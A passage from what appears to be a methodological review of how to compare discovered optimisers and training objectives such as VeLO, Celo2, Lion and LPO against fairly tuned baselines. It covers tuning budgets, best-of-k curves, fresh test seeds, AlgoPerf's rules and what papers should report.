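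The study compares VeLO with these baselines untuned, which suits the benchmark's category for methods that need no tuning by the user. Each optimiser had one set of default values for all four workloads, and the three Adam variants also had a standard schedule. If VeLO loses to untuned Adam, it would presumably lose to tuned Adam as well, but its wins are less informative.

The researchers measured the loss after a fixed budget and the time needed to reach a target. The target was the best median result that any optimiser achieved at 75% of the budget.

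### The setting that VeLO still needs

VeLO requires the total number of training steps in advance. Rezk and colleagues gave it either the number that would fit in the full time budget or 75% of that number. VeLO reached the training target on Criteo only with the shorter setting, in 6,088 seconds, and on OGBG only with the longer one, in 13,215 seconds. Because the better value depends on the workload, Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO is not free of hyperparameters.

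The planned number of training steps matters because VeLO adjusts its step sizes over the whole run to fit it. If the number is too low, VeLO shrinks its steps before reaching a good solution. If it is too high, VeLO may still be taking large steps when the run ends. Extending a finished run is awkward for the same reason. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing on 620 tasks, and simply carrying on past the planned end was the worst in 52% of cases.

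This finding corrects the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters, but it doesn't put VeLO at a disadvantage to Adam. A decaying schedule for Adam also needs a planned end, which Rezk and colleagues set at 75% of the expected number of steps. Adam also needs values for its learning rate and other constants. VeLO's shorter setting therefore matches the scheduled baselines more closely, especially when the targets come from results at 75% of the budget.

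### Quality and speed

The next table gives losses after equal numbers of steps, averaged over repeated runs. Validation loss is measured on data the model did not train on. Lower is better for every loss in the table.

| Workload | Adam, training | NAdamW, training | VeLO, training | Adam, validation | NAdamW, validation | VeLO, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
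| FastMRI | 0.2702 | 0.2750 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.944 | 1.635 | 1.502 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0197 | 0.0153 | 0.0515 | 0.0483 | 0.0522 |

Plain Adam had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four workloads, although the difference on Criteo was tiny. Comparing VeLO with Adam alone avoids the benefit that the baselines would get from selecting the best of five on each workload. VeLO had the lowest training loss on OGBG and the lowest validation loss on ImageNet. Its validation loss on OGBG was the highest of all six optimisers, but this is misleading because its average precision, the benchmark's measure for that workload, was 27.6%, between Adam's 27.4% and NAdamW's 27.7%.

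Rezk and colleagues measured speed with the benchmark's combined score, which is 1 for an optimiser that reaches every target first. The table shows the results by wall-clock time.

| Optimiser | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 of 4 | 0.24 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
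| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, shorter setting | 1 of 4 | 0.16 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |
| Heavy Ball and Nesterov | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

Adam reached every training target fastest, which is strong evidence against VeLO's claimed speed because VeLO's search directly rewarded low training loss. When the researchers counted steps instead of seconds, VeLO's training score fell to 0.00, but this exaggerates its weakness. Judging by the published step counts, this version of the score gives no credit to an optimiser that needs more than about 1.5 times as many steps as the fastest. VeLO just missed that cut-off on both Criteo, where it needed 1.502 times as many steps as Adam, and OGBG, where it needed 1.511 times as many.

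VeLO did best on validation targets. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly because several workloads were overfitting, so lowering the training loss further made validation results worse. VeLO lowered training loss less effectively, and because its steps were slower, it took fewer of them in the time allowed. Tuning could probably produce the same benefit, though a user who wants a good model may not care why it validates well. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy, against 69.9% for Adam and 71.4% for NAdamW. An appendix also lists 77.5% under the unexplained label "HPO", which usually stands for hyperparameter optimisation. This is probably a tuned baseline, in which case it beat VeLO by 4.6 percentage points on the workload where VeLO's win had been clearest.

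### How far the re-evaluation reaches

Four workloads with three runs each are a small sample, and some results depend on very small differences. For example, Adam missed the FastMRI validation target by about 0.06 percentage points.

The two studies also disagree about the workloads they share. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam at lowering training loss on ImageNet with ResNet-50 but lost on OGBG. Rezk and colleagues found the opposite on both. They used a newer version of the benchmark and different settings for Adam. They suspect that their default schedule may have worked better than the settings found in the original 20 trials, so 20 random trials of two settings may not be enough to guarantee a strong baseline.

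Rezk and colleagues did not rerun the 83 small tasks, so VeLO's advantage on those tasks stands. Metz and colleagues designed those tasks to resemble the ones used in the search. Given both studies, VeLO is most likely very good on small problems like those used in the search and unreliable elsewhere. The original baselines also lacked a schedule, which may have widened VeLO's lead.

### Celo and PyLO

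Later work on learned optimisers supports the suspicion about schedules. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) trained an optimiser called Celo in 24 GPU-hours and tested it on 17 of the 83 small tasks. They reused the baseline results released with VeLO, which covered 15 learning rates for each ordinary optimiser and 1,000 configurations for NAdamW. Celo reached tuned Adam's final loss about 1.86 times as fast as Adam did, by interquartile mean.

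Celo has separate networks for the update rule and the schedule, so the researchers could test each part. Each score is the best Adam run's final loss divided by that of the optimiser under test, so a score above 1 is better than tuned Adam. Celo's update rule without its learned schedule scored 0.99. Adam's rule with a learned schedule scored 1.06, and the full Celo scored 1.20. Scheduling therefore accounted for a good part of Celo's lead over learning-rate-tuned Adam, although the learned rule clearly helped once a schedule was in place.

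Celo also outperformed a smaller version of VeLO that the researchers trained on Celo's four image tasks. This suggests that Celo has the better design for a small search, but it doesn't show that Celo beats the VeLO that took 4,000 TPU-months to train.

In *PyLO* (2026), Janson, Thérien and colleagues rewrote VeLO for the PyTorch library and tested it on two realistic tasks. An image model with 86 million parameters reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet with VeLO and 77.2% with Adam. A language model with 355 million parameters finished with a loss of 2.89 with VeLO and 2.91 with Adam. VeLO did better in these tests than Rezk and colleagues' training scores would suggest.

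*PyLO* describes its Adam baseline as tuned but doesn't say how many trials it had. It lists a learning rate of 0.004 for the image model but doesn't list one for the language model. The researchers tried several weight decay values and schedules for VeLO, which made little difference on the image task. Without repeated runs or a documented search for Adam, a gap of 0.02 in loss is weak evidence that VeLO is better.

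VeLO's own computation also makes each training step slower. In a test with the 355-million-parameter model and small batches on one GPU, a full step took 873 milliseconds with VeLO and 610 with Adam. The relative slowdown is smaller with larger batches. But a comparison at equal numbers of steps, like the one on the language model, leaves out the extra time, which an Adam user could use for more steps or tuning.

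### Celo2 brings tuning back

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), the successor to Celo, no longer tries to remove tuning entirely. The new optimiser learns only the update rule and leaves the learning rate to the user. The paper reports that Celo fails on large tasks because it also learns its schedule. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, yet it remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where VeLO did badly.

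The researchers tried seven learning rates each for Celo2 and AdamW and kept the best, but ran VeLO only once, in its default mode. VeLO's developers intended it to be used this way, but Celo2's lead over it comes partly from having seven trials instead of one. The comparison between Celo2 and AdamW is more even. When the researchers used PPO to train agents on Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched a carefully tuned AdamW, while agents trained with VeLO stopped improving at much lower returns.

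### Lion and the control for constants

Lion is a discovered optimiser that a person can write down in a few lines. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it by evolving short programs, starting from AdamW. Each mutation added, deleted or altered one statement. The search cost about 3,000 TPU-days, and the researchers then simplified a winning program by hand. With g for the gradient and m for its running average, the result is

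θ ← θ − α × ( sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λθ )

where λ is the strength of weight decay. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount at each step. Lion stores one running average where Adam stores two, which saves memory.

Chen and colleagues ran a control that is missing from the work on LPO and CG-FPD. They restricted the same evolutionary search to AdamW's constants and gave it four times the compute, but the full search still did significantly better. Changing the form of the update rule therefore helped more than tuning AdamW's constants, at least on the small tasks used in the search, where a trial took under 20 minutes on one chip.

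This control doesn't extend to full-sized models, for which Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut compute by up to a factor of five on a large image dataset and up to a factor of two on language modelling. They also noted that Lion's advantage was not statistically significant on some large language and image–text datasets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, warns that an optimiser found on small proxy tasks may not transfer to full-scale training.

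### Speed-ups after separate tuning

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with Lion and nine other optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately, starting from settings close to those in its original paper. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. For larger models, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale, and at 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated the settings from smaller models.

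They measured speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The table compares their results with earlier claims. Muon and Soap treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of scaling each update separately. Mars and Cautious are variants of AdamW, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
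|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Mars and Cautious | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain | – |
| Lion | up to 2× | at most 5% slower, sometimes faster | – |

A weak baseline can account for most of the difference. Several of the earlier papers had used GPT-3's recipe for AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, as large a gain as those papers claimed for their new optimisers. Soap's developers had tuned their baseline independently, and their claim was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

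Lion performed roughly as well as AdamW but fell further behind as models grew. Using the same settings for both would have made Lion look worse, because its best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's was about 0.1. Lion still uses less memory than AdamW.

The gains that survived tuning were small and came from hand-designed optimisers. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer did better on downstream tests, averaging 66.98% against AdamW's 67.15%. Rankings also depend on the set-up. Wen and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Mars beat Muon, and they attribute the disagreement largely to that study's smaller batches.

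Celo2's AdamW baseline may not have been fully tuned. The search for AdamW's learning rate stopped at 0.001, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008 on models with 520 million parameters. The two projects used different model designs and data, so the best rate for Celo2's tests may be lower. But if it was still above 0.001, AdamW would have fallen short of its best performance even though both optimisers had seven trials.

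## How to give both sides an equal tuning budget

Giving Celo2 and AdamW the same number of trials did not guarantee that both were well tuned. "Equal tuning" can mean something other than an equal number of trials, and experiments based on different meanings test different things.

### Four designs

| Design | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared settings | Runs both methods at the baseline's settings | Can a user swap in the new objective without re-tuning? |
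| Equal trials | Gives both methods the same number of tuning trials on each task | Which method should a user with that many trials choose? |
| Full-budget baseline | Spends the whole discovery budget on the baseline's own settings | Did the improvement require a new form of objective? |
| Budget curve | Plots each method's expected score against the number of trials | Does the better method change with the budget? |

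Lu and colleagues used shared settings for most of their tests of LPO. A win under this design is useful to anyone who already runs PPO, but the result can depend heavily on which settings the two methods share. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, which introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers on eight training tasks. Every setting did at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best setting for that task. (They trained once per setting, so luck inflates the best scores and the true figure is probably somewhat lower.)

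Giving both objectives the same number of tuning trials suits a user with a new task and a fixed amount of compute. But it doesn't count the earlier runs used to develop an objective, which may have tuned constants that are now part of the formula, as happened when GPT-4 wrote DiscoPOP.

The full-budget baseline deals with that problem. For LPO, this means using the same 21,504 runs to search PPO's clipping range, epochs (passes over each batch), entropy bonus and learning rate. If PPO then catches up on held-out tasks, the new form was unnecessary; otherwise, tuning those four settings can't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of control for Lion, searching only AdamW's constants. The winner needs a fresh test, because the best of 21,504 equally good candidates would be expected to score about four standard deviations above average by chance.

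Giving both sides an equal tuning budget doubles the compute a project needs, but a small part of that budget may give most of the benefit. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO automatically on three Brax tasks, starting from the simulator's own code. With a budget of 16 full training runs, the best of their tuning tools achieved a better average rank than the recommended hand-tuned settings. It did so again with 64 runs, which is 0.3% of LPO's search. This also weakens the case that Lu and colleagues' Brax baseline was already close to its best, though an average rank over three tasks doesn't show how many points PPO gained.

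### Best-of-k curves

A budget curve needs no extra training if the researcher has kept the scores from a random search. Suppose the search had B trials, with scores sorted from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate the expected best score from k trials as the sum, over i from 1 to B, of

vᵢ × [ (i/B)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/B)ᵏ ]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that k random draws from the B scores all fall among the lowest i. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that vᵢ is the best of the k.

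Here is an invented example with five trials per method. The discovered loss scores 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84, and PPO scores 40, 62, 75, 86 and 92. At k = 1, all five weights are 0.2 and the formula gives the plain averages, 81 and 71. At k = 5, the weights are 0.0003, 0.0099, 0.0675, 0.2499 and 0.6723, so PPO's expected best score is

0.0003 × 40 + 0.0099 × 62 + 0.0675 × 75 + 0.2499 × 86 + 0.6723 × 92 ≈ 89.0

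and the discovered loss's is 83.3. The discovered loss leads by 10 points with one trial and trails by almost 6 with five. A researcher could publish either result from the same ten runs.

The last two columns of the next table use a correction from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*.

| k | Discovered loss | PPO | Discovered loss, corrected | PPO, corrected |
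|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 |

Dodge and colleagues' formula can draw the same trial twice, which makes its estimates too low on average. Tang and colleagues instead average over sets of k different trials, so the weight on vᵢ becomes C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(B, k), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. In the example, the correction is larger for PPO, whose scores vary more, and it changes the winner at k = 2. In simulations based on real results for two text classifiers, with 25 trials each, Tang and colleagues also found that the original formula on average ranked the wrong classifier first for k between 20 and 25.

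The corrected estimate can still be very uncertain when k is close to B, because it then depends on one or two top scores. The usual error bars, made by resampling the trials, don't help much. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 trials, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by k = 20. It is safer to run many more trials than the largest k on the plot. The formulas also assume that the settings are drawn at random, so they don't apply to a tuner that chooses each trial based on earlier results.

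In practice, rankings do change with the budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal among three search systems that use a language model to evolve programs. On a task of planning data transfers, the system that ranked last on a single run ranked first on the best of 40 runs.

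### Why equal trial counts can still be unfair

A tuning trial is less useful when the search range is badly chosen. Dahl and colleagues showed this by comparing two search ranges for AdamW, with a simulated budget of 20 trials for each. The narrow range covered learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5, with momentum fixed. The wider range included all of the narrow one, extended much further in both directions, and also varied the momentum.

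| Workload and measure | Narrow range | Broad range |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, error | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, error | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech, word error | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

The narrow range gave better results on all eight workloads. Dahl and colleagues sampled on a logarithmic scale, where the narrow range covers about 39% of the broad range for learning rate and 25% for weight decay, or roughly a tenth of the combinations. Only about two of the 20 broad trials would have fallen inside it. With unlimited trials, the broad range would do at least as well, so the right width depends on the budget. An experimenter who knows the new method well will naturally give it a well-placed range, and can weaken the baseline without noticing.

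The number of hyperparameters matters too. Suppose that a third of each hyperparameter's range is good and that a trial succeeds only if every value is good. With two hyperparameters, one random trial in nine succeeds, and 20 trials have a 91% chance of at least one success. With seven, one trial in 2,187 succeeds, and the chance falls to 0.9%. Real searches usually have better odds. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but these differed between tasks, so an experimenter can't safely leave any out.

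*DeepOBS* (2019), an earlier optimiser benchmark, requires the same computational budget for methods with different numbers of hyperparameters. This stops an experimenter from giving the more complicated method extra trials, but that method may be further from its best score when the budget runs out. An equal budget is therefore fair for comparing what a user can achieve with 20 trials, but poor for finding out which method would score higher when fully tuned.

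In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 settings each for NAdamW, Muon, DiLoCo and AdEMAMix on the nine workloads of the current AlgoPerf benchmark. DiLoCo alternates many AdamW steps with one larger step, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average to AdamW. Each optimiser's score is the time allowed divided by the time it took to reach the target, averaged over workloads, so higher is better.

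| Optimiser | Hyperparameters searched | Settings scoring 0.2 or less | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is the best choice for someone who must use one setting everywhere, and Muon is clearly the best for someone who can tune on each workload. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because almost any setting of it works tolerably. A paper promoting any of these three could find a defensible protocol in which it wins. AdEMAMix did have the most hyperparameters and the most failures, but NAdamW had the fewest and still failed 70% of the time, so a count of hyperparameters is only a rough guide to how hard a method is to tune. (Some of the times behind these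 scores are extrapolations from runs that hadn't reached the target.)

Two methods can also get the same number of tuning trials but be tuned for different goals. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ImageNet for training runs of 233,333 and 186,666 steps, and the two median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%. Someone who took the longer run from an old paper as a baseline could cut training time by 20% just by shortening the learning-rate schedule. If the original researchers only wanted the lowest error, they had no reason to look for the shorter run.

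### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by MLCommons, deals with these problems by treating the tuning procedure as part of the method. Each workload fixes the data, model, loss and hardware, and a team supplies only the training algorithm. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a target result on each workload, compared with the fastest submission. Rezk and colleagues used an early version of AlgoPerf to re-evaluate VeLO.

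A team chooses between two tracks. In the external tuning track, it declares a range for every hyperparameter in advance and must use the same ranges for all workloads. Under the 2023 rules, the organisers draw 20 settings from these ranges for each workload and record the fastest. They repeat this five times with new seeds and take the median, which estimates what a typical user would get from the declared ranges. Instead of ranges, a team can submit a list of 20 settings.

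On the self-tuning track, the algorithm gets one run per repetition and has no settings for anyone to adjust. It may tune itself during the run, but the time this takes counts as part of the run. The 2023 rules allowed these runs three times as long.

The first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the organisers cut the number of trials from 20 to five, and that scoring still took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines. Distributed Shampoo, which scales updates using whole matrices of gradient statistics, won the external track and trained about 28% faster than the tuned NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces a decaying learning rate with averaging of the model's weights, won the self-tuning track. It was about 8% faster than that track's baseline, which no other self-tuning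 entry beat.

Schedule-Free AdamW was also about 10% faster than the external baseline on the seven workloads that both could train, although the baseline had five parallel trials on each. This is better evidence for a tuning-free method than VeLO's developers had, because the organisers controlled the baselines and targets. Even so, no submission on either track reached every target.

The current version of the benchmark adds a language model and newer GPUs. Kasimbeg and colleagues' 2026 results cover 13 self-tuning submissions, and an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, reaching six of nine targets. The runner-up was called AdEMAMix but was in effect AdamW, because AdEMAMix's slow average takes 500,000 steps to phase in and no workload trains for much more than about 113,000. When the working group switched the slow average on properly, AdEMAMix came twelfth. A paper that reported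 only the runner-up's score could easily have credited AdEMAMix with the success of a carefully tuned baseline.

Muon came sixth. Changing only its settings, not its code, raised its score from 0.31 to 0.42, a bigger improvement than the working group got from spreading its computation more efficiently over the GPUs. Lion, the only optimiser on the list that came from a program search, appears to have finished eleventh. Each result is for one configuration across nine very different workloads, which is a hard test for any method that needs tuning.

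AlgoPerf can't settle comparisons of discovered losses, because it fixes the loss and excludes reinforcement learning. But its rules would carry over to a reinforcement learning benchmark. Such a benchmark could fix the tasks and the number of environment steps, let teams submit a loss and the hyperparameter ranges to search, and give PPO's supporters the same chance to submit a better-tuned PPO.

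### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Even with equal tuning budgets, a comparison can be unfair if the reported scores come from the seeds used for tuning. Eimer and colleagues used a budget of 10 full training runs to tune PPO on Acrobot, where an agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. They then trained new agents with the chosen settings and new seeds. The scores below are the number of steps needed, so lower is better, and an agent that never succeeds scores about 500. The tuning tool DEHB tests many settings in short runs and gives longer runs to the best.

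| Tuning tool | Seeds per setting | Score on tuning seeds | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |

The settings that scored best on the tuning seeds were nearly useless with other seeds. Random search's score worsened much less, but still by 59 steps when each setting was tried with one seed. In the CG-FPD comparison, PPO and CG-FPD differed by only 27 steps on the same task. So if one side of a comparison reports scores from its tuning seeds and the other reports scores from fresh seeds, the gap caused by this difference in procedure can be larger than the gap between the methods.

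Using more seeds for each setting doesn't fully solve the problem. It helped random search up to three seeds, but results beyond that were mixed, and it didn't help DEHB on Acrobot at all. A small budget and a simple task may have made the effect unusually large, but testing on fresh seeds takes only a few extra runs, so there is little excuse for skipping it. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new method and the baseline the same budget, search space and test seeds, and re-tuning the baseline if researchers can't find out how it was originally tuned.

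### Crediting the search method

Papers on discovered objectives often also claim that their search method is good at finding them. Testing this claim requires comparing the method with a simpler search given the same budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) compares elaborate systems for evolving programs with two very simple methods. Random sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

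| Domain | Budget for each method | Elaborate system | Random sampling level or ahead | Sequential sampling level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle machine-learning contests | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
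| Agent scaffolds for a mathematics exam | 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | level with ShinkaEvolve | not tested |

On the mathematical bounds, sequential sampling won on four problems and tied on two. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because runs were expensive, and taking the better of the two simple methods in each row gives the simple side two chances. So the table is weak evidence that simple sampling is better, but fairly good evidence that the elaborate systems have no large advantage at these budgets.

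The prompt turned out to give a hidden advantage, as a good search range does. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints about where to place the circles. It reached its published result in all three runs with those hints but in only one of three with a plain prompt, so a competitor with a plain prompt would have looked like a worse search method.

Later work suggests that measuring search budgets in programs overstated evolution's advantage over independent sampling. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 search runs on five tasks. An evolved proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. In the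 other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23 to 28%. These margins may understate evolution's advantage in longer runs, since evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped and sampling had nearly levelled off.

They also checked the winning programs and found that, on a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolved program scored five times as high as the sampling baseline because it scheduled only three of the transactions. After they excluded such programs, the advantage over the baseline fell to 2%.

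None of these tasks involved finding a training loss. Testing each of DiscoPOP's candidates meant training a language model, which takes so much compute that a few thousand extra tokens would hardly matter, so the budget should be counted in inner training runs. But the same control is missing. To show that the feedback loop in DiscoPOP's search helped, Lu and colleagues would have needed about 100 losses that GPT-4 wrote independently from the same prompt, each with one training run. If the best of those had matched DiscoPOP, the DiscoPOP loss would be no worse, but GPT-4's knowledge of losses and the number of attempts would explain its performance.

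### Who should pay for the discovery

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should count the compute used to search for the objective. One argument against counting it is that the search is run once, and everyone who later uses the objective benefits. Another is that hand-designed methods also took work to develop. PPO's default settings, for example, come from years of trial and error by many people, and comparisons don't count those runs in PPO's budget.

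Dahl and colleagues come close to this position. They say nobody can really measure the tuning effort behind a published algorithm, and that "off the books" tuning is harmless if the algorithm works on new workloads. So AlgoPerf's rules allow default settings found in a compute-intensive earlier search. They also allow learned algorithms if the team discloses the tasks it trained them on. But a submission may not recognise a workload and look up the answer.

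The opposing argument is that the same compute could have gone into the baseline. This argument is stronger when the discovered objective began as a modification of the baseline, as LPO did, because the objective then benefits from years of uncounted work on PPO as well as thousands of runs of its own. Tuned settings can also be shared as easily as a formula, so many users can benefit from the compute used to tune a baseline, just as they can from the compute used to discover an objective.

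A break-even calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let D be the cost of discovery in training runs, b the number of trials that PPO needs to reach some score on a new task, and d the number that the discovered loss needs to reach it. After N tasks, users of the discovered loss have spent D + dN runs in total and PPO's users have spent bN. The discovery has paid for itself once

N > D / (b − d)

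The table uses LPO's 21,504 runs for D. The other numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Runs saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| PPO needs 20 trials, the discovered loss 1 | 19 | 1,132 |
| PPO needs 20 trials, the discovered loss 5 | 15 | 1,434 |
| The discovered loss needs 1 trial but fails on half of tasks, and the user then tunes PPO | 9 | 2,390 |
| PPO needs 20 trials, the discovered loss 1, and each later run costs as much as 100 search runs | 1,900 | 12 |

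A widely used loss could reach any of these numbers. The last row is the best case for discovery, since a search on small tasks takes little compute and would save more than that almost immediately if its result worked on large ones. VeLO relied on this kind of transfer, but it did badly on the largest models, where the savings would have been greatest.

Suppose someone uses 2,000 runs to search for better general-purpose PPO settings and publishes them, and PPO then needs only five trials on a new task. The discovered loss now saves four runs per task but took 19,504 more runs to find than the PPO settings, so it breaks even after 4,876 tasks instead of 1,132. If PPO worked on the first trial with the new settings, the discovered loss would save no trials, and finding it would be worthwhile only if it reached scores that PPO can't reach at any setting.

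The compute spent on discovery matters to anyone deciding whether to run another search or explaining where a gain came from, but not to a user choosing between two published losses, since nobody can recover it. People in the first group need the full-budget baseline, or at least enough of PPO's budget curve to see where it flattens. Adding the discovery compute to one side's score would be much less informative.

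### What a paper should report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from 2018 against their own reporting checklist, and none included every item. For a discovered objective, a paper should give:

- the number and length of all inner training runs in the search, including abandoned searches;
- the range, number of trials and tuning tool for each hyperparameter of both methods, and the source of any settings that the researchers inherited;
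- the tasks and seeds used for the search, for tuning and for the final test;
- every tuning score for both methods, so that readers can draw the best-of-k curves;
- the baseline's score after a search over its own settings, with the discovery budget or as much of it as the researchers could afford;
- the baseline's score in the strongest public implementation;
- final scores for each fresh seed, and whether they come from the end of training or the best checkpoint;
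- for claims about the search method, the result of independent sampling with the same model, prompt and budget.
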